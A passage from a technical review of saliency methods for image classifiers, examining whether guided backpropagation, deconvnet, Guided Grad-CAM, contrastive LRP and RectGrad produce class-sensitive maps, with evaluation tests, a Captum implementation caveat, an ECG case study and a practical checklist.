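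If a method gives the same map for all four classes in a grid, its average score is exactly 0.25, however crisp the map is. For example, suppose the map places 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its positive values on the four photographs. Its scores for the four classes are then 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.25. Rescaling the map for one class doesn't change these shares, so the average stays the same. Grids therefore remove the advantage that a class-insensitive method has on single-object photographs.

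A method that produced fresh noise for every class would also average about 0.25, so that score alone doesn't prove that a method is class-insensitive. Measuring the correlation between the four maps would distinguish the two cases.

The same reasoning applies to the original pointing game, which checks only whether the map's highest value lies on an object of the chosen class. In a photograph of a dog beside a sofa, identical maps for the two classes have their highest value at the same pixel, so they can be right for at most one class. This limit doesn't apply when each photograph contains one object, and Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre does well in that case. Localisation remains a common measure of quality. *Playing the Network Backward* uses it to compare new backward rules on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Such scores are evidence of class sensitivity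 only if the pictures contain objects of more than one class.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that two breeds of dog share features, so a dog in one corner of a grid can raise the score of the breed in another. The grid test would then penalize a faithful map for highlighting both dogs. Rao and colleagues' stricter version, DiFull, prevents this by cutting every connection between a class's score and the other photographs. But this also makes the test useless for detecting class insensitivity in guided backpropagation. The backward signal can't cross a missing connection, so the map is zero on the other three photographs and any non-blank map gets a perfect score. An ordinary grid of clearly different classes is the better test for this.

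Pixel-removal tests should compare classes too. An experimenter could remove the pixels ranked highest in the "sofa" map and measure how far the "dog" score falls. If it falls as far as it does with the "dog" map, the method's success doesn't depend on the class being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) partly does this with a version of ROAR that groups the classes into pairs. It removes the pixels that favour an image's own class over the other class in the pair, then trains a separate classifier for each pair. A method that marked the whole animal for removal could still score well on a pair such as zebras and horses, so this version also needs the comparison with the other class's map.

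## Attempts to make the maps depend on the class, and present use

Several groups have tried to make guided backpropagation maps depend on the class while keeping their crisp detail. The backward ReLU removes most of the difference between classes before the signal reaches the pixels, so a fix must add class information from another source, amplify the small difference that remains, or change the backward rule.

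### Multiplying by a class heatmap

Guided Grad-CAM takes its class information from a Grad-CAM heatmap. To make the heatmap for "cat", Grad-CAM sends the ordinary gradient from the "cat" logit back to the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions in each feature map. This gives each feature map one weight, positive if the feature raises the "cat" score and negative if it lowers it. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results at each position, and sets negative totals to zero.

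On VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 values. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation and got similar results, but with more noise and artefacts.

The heatmap depends on the class because its backward pass goes through the dense layers without a backward ReLU. But each of its values covers an area of about 16 by 16 pixels, so the class affects which areas are bright and has almost no effect on the lines within them. Take a strip of six pixels with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and suppose the guided map is (4, −2, 5, 3, −1, 2) for every class:

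| Class | Heatmap | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4, −2, 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Persian cat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −1, 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Boxer | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 3, −1, 2 |

The method separates the cat from the dog, but its maps for the two breeds of cat are identical after rescaling. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that their "tiger cat" map highlights the cat's stripes, which matter for recognising that kind of cat. But the stripes come from the guided map and would probably appear just as clearly in a map for "Persian cat".

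The Grad-CAM paper compared its maps with those made by covering parts of the image. The rank correlation was 0.254 for the heatmap alone and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, which suggests that the guided map adds little.

### Whether the heatmap separates likely classes

Guided Grad-CAM can only be as class-sensitive as its heatmap. *CASE* tests class sensitivity by comparing a method's maps for the network's top two predicted classes on each image. It takes the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and calculates the share that the two maps have in common. A method passes if the median overlap across many images is significantly below 50%, according to a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

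On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with DenseNet-201 but not with ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. The p-values for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were 1, which in a one-sided test means that the overlap was clearly above half. Even with DenseNet-201, Grad-CAM failed when the heatmap came from the final normalisation layer. Guided Grad-CAM can therefore produce different maps for a cat and a dog and still highlight much the same area for the two most likely classes.

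The paper's own method changes the gradient before making the heatmap. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that lies along this average. The resulting heatmaps passed the test on all four networks. Multiplying a guided map by such a heatmap would still leave the fine detail the same for every class.

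### Subtracting a map for the other classes

Contrastive methods make one map for the class and another for its opposite, then subtract the second from the first. Gu and colleagues did this with LRP. They built the opposite of "zebra" either by spreading the zebra score evenly over all the other logits or by reversing the signs of the last-layer weights for "zebra", which creates a "non-zebra" logit. LRP passes a fixed total down through the layers, so the two maps have the same sum and need no rescaling before subtraction. On photographs of zebras and elephants, the contrastive maps highlighted only the animal whose class was being explained.

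The second construction comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). Their backward rule is essentially LRP's z⁺ rule. They subtract the two signals just below the logits, then send the difference down to the layer where they read off the map. They tested this with the pointing game on a difficult subset of PASCAL VOC photographs, in which the target object is small and another category is present. Subtraction raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3%.

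Subtraction also raised the accuracy of an improved version of deconvnet from 49.4% to 67.7%, compared with 42.6% for always pointing at the centre of the picture. With this version, subtraction needs two separate backward passes because the rule isn't linear. The result is good evidence that deconvnet maps contain some information about where each class is, even though a viewer can't see it. Subtraction is useless for the absolute values of the plain gradient, which are identical for a class and its opposite.

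In the two-pixel network from the first section, the guided map was (3, 0) for the original target and (0, 2) for the reversed one. Subtracting the second map from the first gives (3, −2), which is the plain gradient. Subtraction always recovers the plain gradient in a network with one hidden layer, because the second pass restores the negative signals that the first pass deleted. In a deeper network, later backward ReLUs act on the two signals separately, so the difference is no longer the plain gradient.

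Subtraction makes the maps worse at outlining a whole object, because the contrastive map usually keeps only the object's most distinctive part. On ImageNet, subtraction raised the localisation error of Zhang and colleagues' own method from 38.7% to 57.0%.

### What remains when the maps are nearly equal

Suppose a photograph has four regions and the maps for "cat" and "dog" assign them these percentages:

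| | Cat | Dog | Fence | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "cat" | 40.2 | 39.9 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Map for "dog" | 39.8 | 40.1 | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| Difference | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Positive part, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final map looks like a perfect explanation of "cat", but rescaling hides that the difference it shows was only 0.4% of the original map's total.

Subtraction also makes errors look important. Suppose noise raises the "dog" map's value on the dog from 40.1 to 42.0, and the user divides each map by its largest value before subtracting. The rescaled difference is then (1, 0, 0.26, 0.06), so the fence now seems to support "cat". Gu and colleagues warn about this problem when applying subtraction to methods other than LRP. Zhang and colleagues reduced it by dividing each deconvnet map by the sum of its absolute values, which a single noisy pixel hardly changes in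 a full-size map.

Sixt and colleagues give a real example using LRP on VGG-16. They rescaled the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the spaniel map from the cat map. The L1 norm of the difference, a measure based on absolute values, was only 0.000371.

They object that contrastive methods don't prevent the underlying convergence. In their two-unit example from the section on competing explanations, the "cat" and "dog" signals start (1, −1) apart. The difference shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer, so after three layers it is (0.027, −0.027). Subtracting one signal from the other removes the part they share, but it doesn't stop the difference from shrinking.

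With more units, the remaining differences can also look alike. Suppose classes differ in two ways, and each layer shrinks one difference to 60% of its size and the other to 20%. After three layers, 22% of the first remains but less than 1% of the second. Contrastive maps for many pairs of classes would then show the same pattern, differing only in sign and strength. This fits Sixt and colleagues' prediction that contrastive excitation backpropagation would become class-insensitive again in a network with more dense layers. The calculation applies to linear rules such as z⁺, and only by analogy to guided backpropagation.

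Contrastive maps can still be useful in the networks people use, as the pointing results show. But Gu and colleagues found that similar classes still get similar maps, and similar classes are often the ones a user most wants to tell apart.

### Letting classes compete for each pixel

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, multiply the gradient of each class's logit by the image and compare the results across classes at each pixel. A positive value for the chosen class stays in the map only if no other class has a higher value at that pixel, and a negative value stays only if no other class has a lower one.

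The votes are comparable because they sum to the logit in a ReLU network without added constants. Guided maps don't have this property, as the two-pixel network showed.

Competition would probably fail on guided maps for another reason. If the maps for two classes have the same pattern but one is three times as strong, the stronger class wins every pixel, so its map stays the same and the other class gets a blank map. This could easily happen, since Gu and Tresp found that strength differed by up to a factor of five.

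### Raising the threshold

RectGrad, from Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, changes the backward rule itself. It multiplies each unit's activation a by the backward signal R and passes R down only if

a · R > τ.

With τ = 0, a signal survives only if both the activation and the signal are positive, which is the guided rule. Adding a tiny positive number to every activation gives the deconvnet rule, because inactive units can then pass the test too. (Kim and colleagues also multiply the finished map by the image and remove negative values, so their exact equivalence is with versions of the two methods that do the same.)

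RectGrad sets τ at each layer to the qth percentile of that layer's products. Between about q = 20 and q = 80, the maps hardly changed and resembled those from guided backpropagation, because most activations are zero, which keeps τ near zero. Above q = 80, the maps became sparser. For a cabbage butterfly, they first showed the insect with nearby flowers or grass, and then, above q = 95, mainly the spots on its wing.

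Kim and colleagues conclude that RectGrad overcomes class insensitivity, but their evidence comes from adversarial images. RectGrad's map often changed when a small alteration to the photograph changed the predicted class. Such an alteration also changes the forward masks, as in Nie and colleagues' panda experiment. A strict threshold may amplify that effect, since a slight change in a · R can move a unit across τ.

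They also argue that Nie and colleagues' proof doesn't cover RectGrad because the products aren't Gaussian and the threshold varies by layer. The proof indeed doesn't cover RectGrad, but a method can recover the image without satisfying the proof's assumptions. Sixt and colleagues tested RectGrad at the recommended q = 98 and still list it among the methods that fail. Their experiments are better evidence on this question because they changed the logit while keeping the image fixed. RectGrad seems to remove irrelevant background, but nobody has shown that it makes the remaining detail depend on the class.

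### What the software does

Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, still offers both guided backpropagation and deconvnet. It attaches a hook to every ReLU module in the network. The hook is code that runs during the backward pass and sets negative values to zero. For guided backpropagation, it acts on the signal after the forward mask, while for deconvnet it acts on the signal before the mask and discards the mask's result.

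The hooks work only if the network's ReLUs are modules. PyTorch also lets a programmer apply ReLU as a function, but Captum's documentation warns that the library doesn't override the gradient properly in that case. If every ReLU is applied as a function, Captum's guided backpropagation returns the plain gradient. If only some are, the result is a mixture of the two rules. Captum doesn't raise an error in either case, and it prints its usual message about setting hooks even when it finds no ReLU modules.

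The same thing happens with GELU and SiLU, smooth alternatives to ReLU that many newer networks use. Captum's code modifies the gradient only at ReLU modules, so it returns the plain gradient for a network with only GELUs. Extending the rules to GELU would also require a new definition, because GELU's slope varies continuously and doesn't cleanly separate active units from inactive ones.

Captum's documentation doesn't cover networks that use one ReLU module in several places. PyTorch normally runs a module's hook each time the module is used, so the rule should apply every time, but it is worth checking this on a small network. The two-pixel network is a good first test of any implementation. Guided backpropagation should return (3, 0) and deconvnet (1, 2). If either returns (3, −2), the software has computed the plain gradient. On a full-size network, a guided map identical to the plain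 gradient suggests the same problem.

### Reading electrocardiograms

*Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to a heart disorder in which an extra electrical pathway connects the upper and lower chambers. Doctors need to locate the pathway before treating it. The researchers trained a small convolutional network to identify which of 24 regions of the heart contains it. They used 8,842 simulated electrocardiograms (ECGs), all from a model of one person's heart. Each ECG has 12 voltage traces, called leads, which form the columns of the network's input image.

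The network was about 95% accurate. Ragonesi and colleagues made Guided Grad-CAM maps for the correctly classified test cases, took absolute values and calculated each lead's share of the total. The chest lead V2 ranked as most important, followed by aVF, V1 and aVL. They infer that the network relies on physiologically meaningful features, and suggest that later models might need only the highest-ranked leads.

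Their main analysis doesn't compare maps for two regions on the same ECG. It does compare lead importance across the 24 regions, but each region has its own set of ECGs, so the signal changes along with the target. They also note that an earlier study of the same simulated data found V2 to be the most sensitive lead. That study looked at how the traces vary with the pathway's position, not at what a network uses. A map that mostly copied strong features of the traces could also favour V2. (Ragonesi and colleagues themselves caution that V2's prominence may reflect this person's heart orientation and electrode positions.)

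The ranking may still be right. The network has only three convolutional layers, each with a ReLU, whereas VGG-16 has 15 layers with ReLUs. In a random dense network, the cosine between two classes' signals reaches only about 0.60 after three backward ReLUs, so these guided maps may depend on the class much more than those from ImageNet classifiers. The researchers could check this by comparing the maps for the two most likely regions for each ECG. This would be especially useful because the true region came second in 39 of the 44 test cases the network got wrong. Replacing V2 with an average trace and measuring the loss of accuracy would test the network's reliance on that lead more directly.

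### A check for class sensitivity

Anyone using guided backpropagation or deconvnet can test their own maps in a few minutes:

1. Choose a few dozen images, including some with two recognisable objects. For each, compute maps for the two likeliest classes and for one unlikely class. Start from the logits, not the probabilities.
2. Divide each map by the sum of its absolute values. Keep the signs, and record the sums before discarding them.
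3. Report the Pearson correlation between each pair of maps. Then add up the absolute values of the colour channels and report the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels, as in *CASE*.
4. Run an edge detector on the same image and measure its overlap with each map in the same way.

Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.99 for guided backpropagation. If the values in two maps followed a Gaussian distribution, this correlation would mean that the maps shared about 88% of their brightest pixels, far above the 50% limit in *CASE*. The experiments in *CASE* covered only heatmap methods, but its test could also be used on guided maps.

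If the maps resemble each other and the edge detector's output, they probably show mostly outlines from the photograph. If they resemble each other but not the edge detector's output, the network's filters are selecting parts of the image in a way that barely depends on the class. Low similarity between classes needs a further check, because noise also produces it. The user can shift the photograph by a pixel or two, recompute both maps and shift them back. A real difference between the classes should stay in the same place.

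If the maps for different classes are very similar, they can't explain why the network chose "dog" over "sofa", or show that a bright region supported the chosen class. They may still be useful for seeing which image details reach the upper layers. For example, a developer who suspects that a network ignores small print on packaging could check whether the letters appear in the guided backpropagation map. If they are missing, the convolutional layers may have filtered them out. Even if the letters are visible, the developer has to cover or alter them in the image to learn whether they affect the network's answer.

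Comparing two networks on the same image can also remain informative, as in Yona and Greenfeld's task with digits and added shapes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that class-insensitive maps may be good enough for some problems, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and the scan contains no conflicting evidence for another class.
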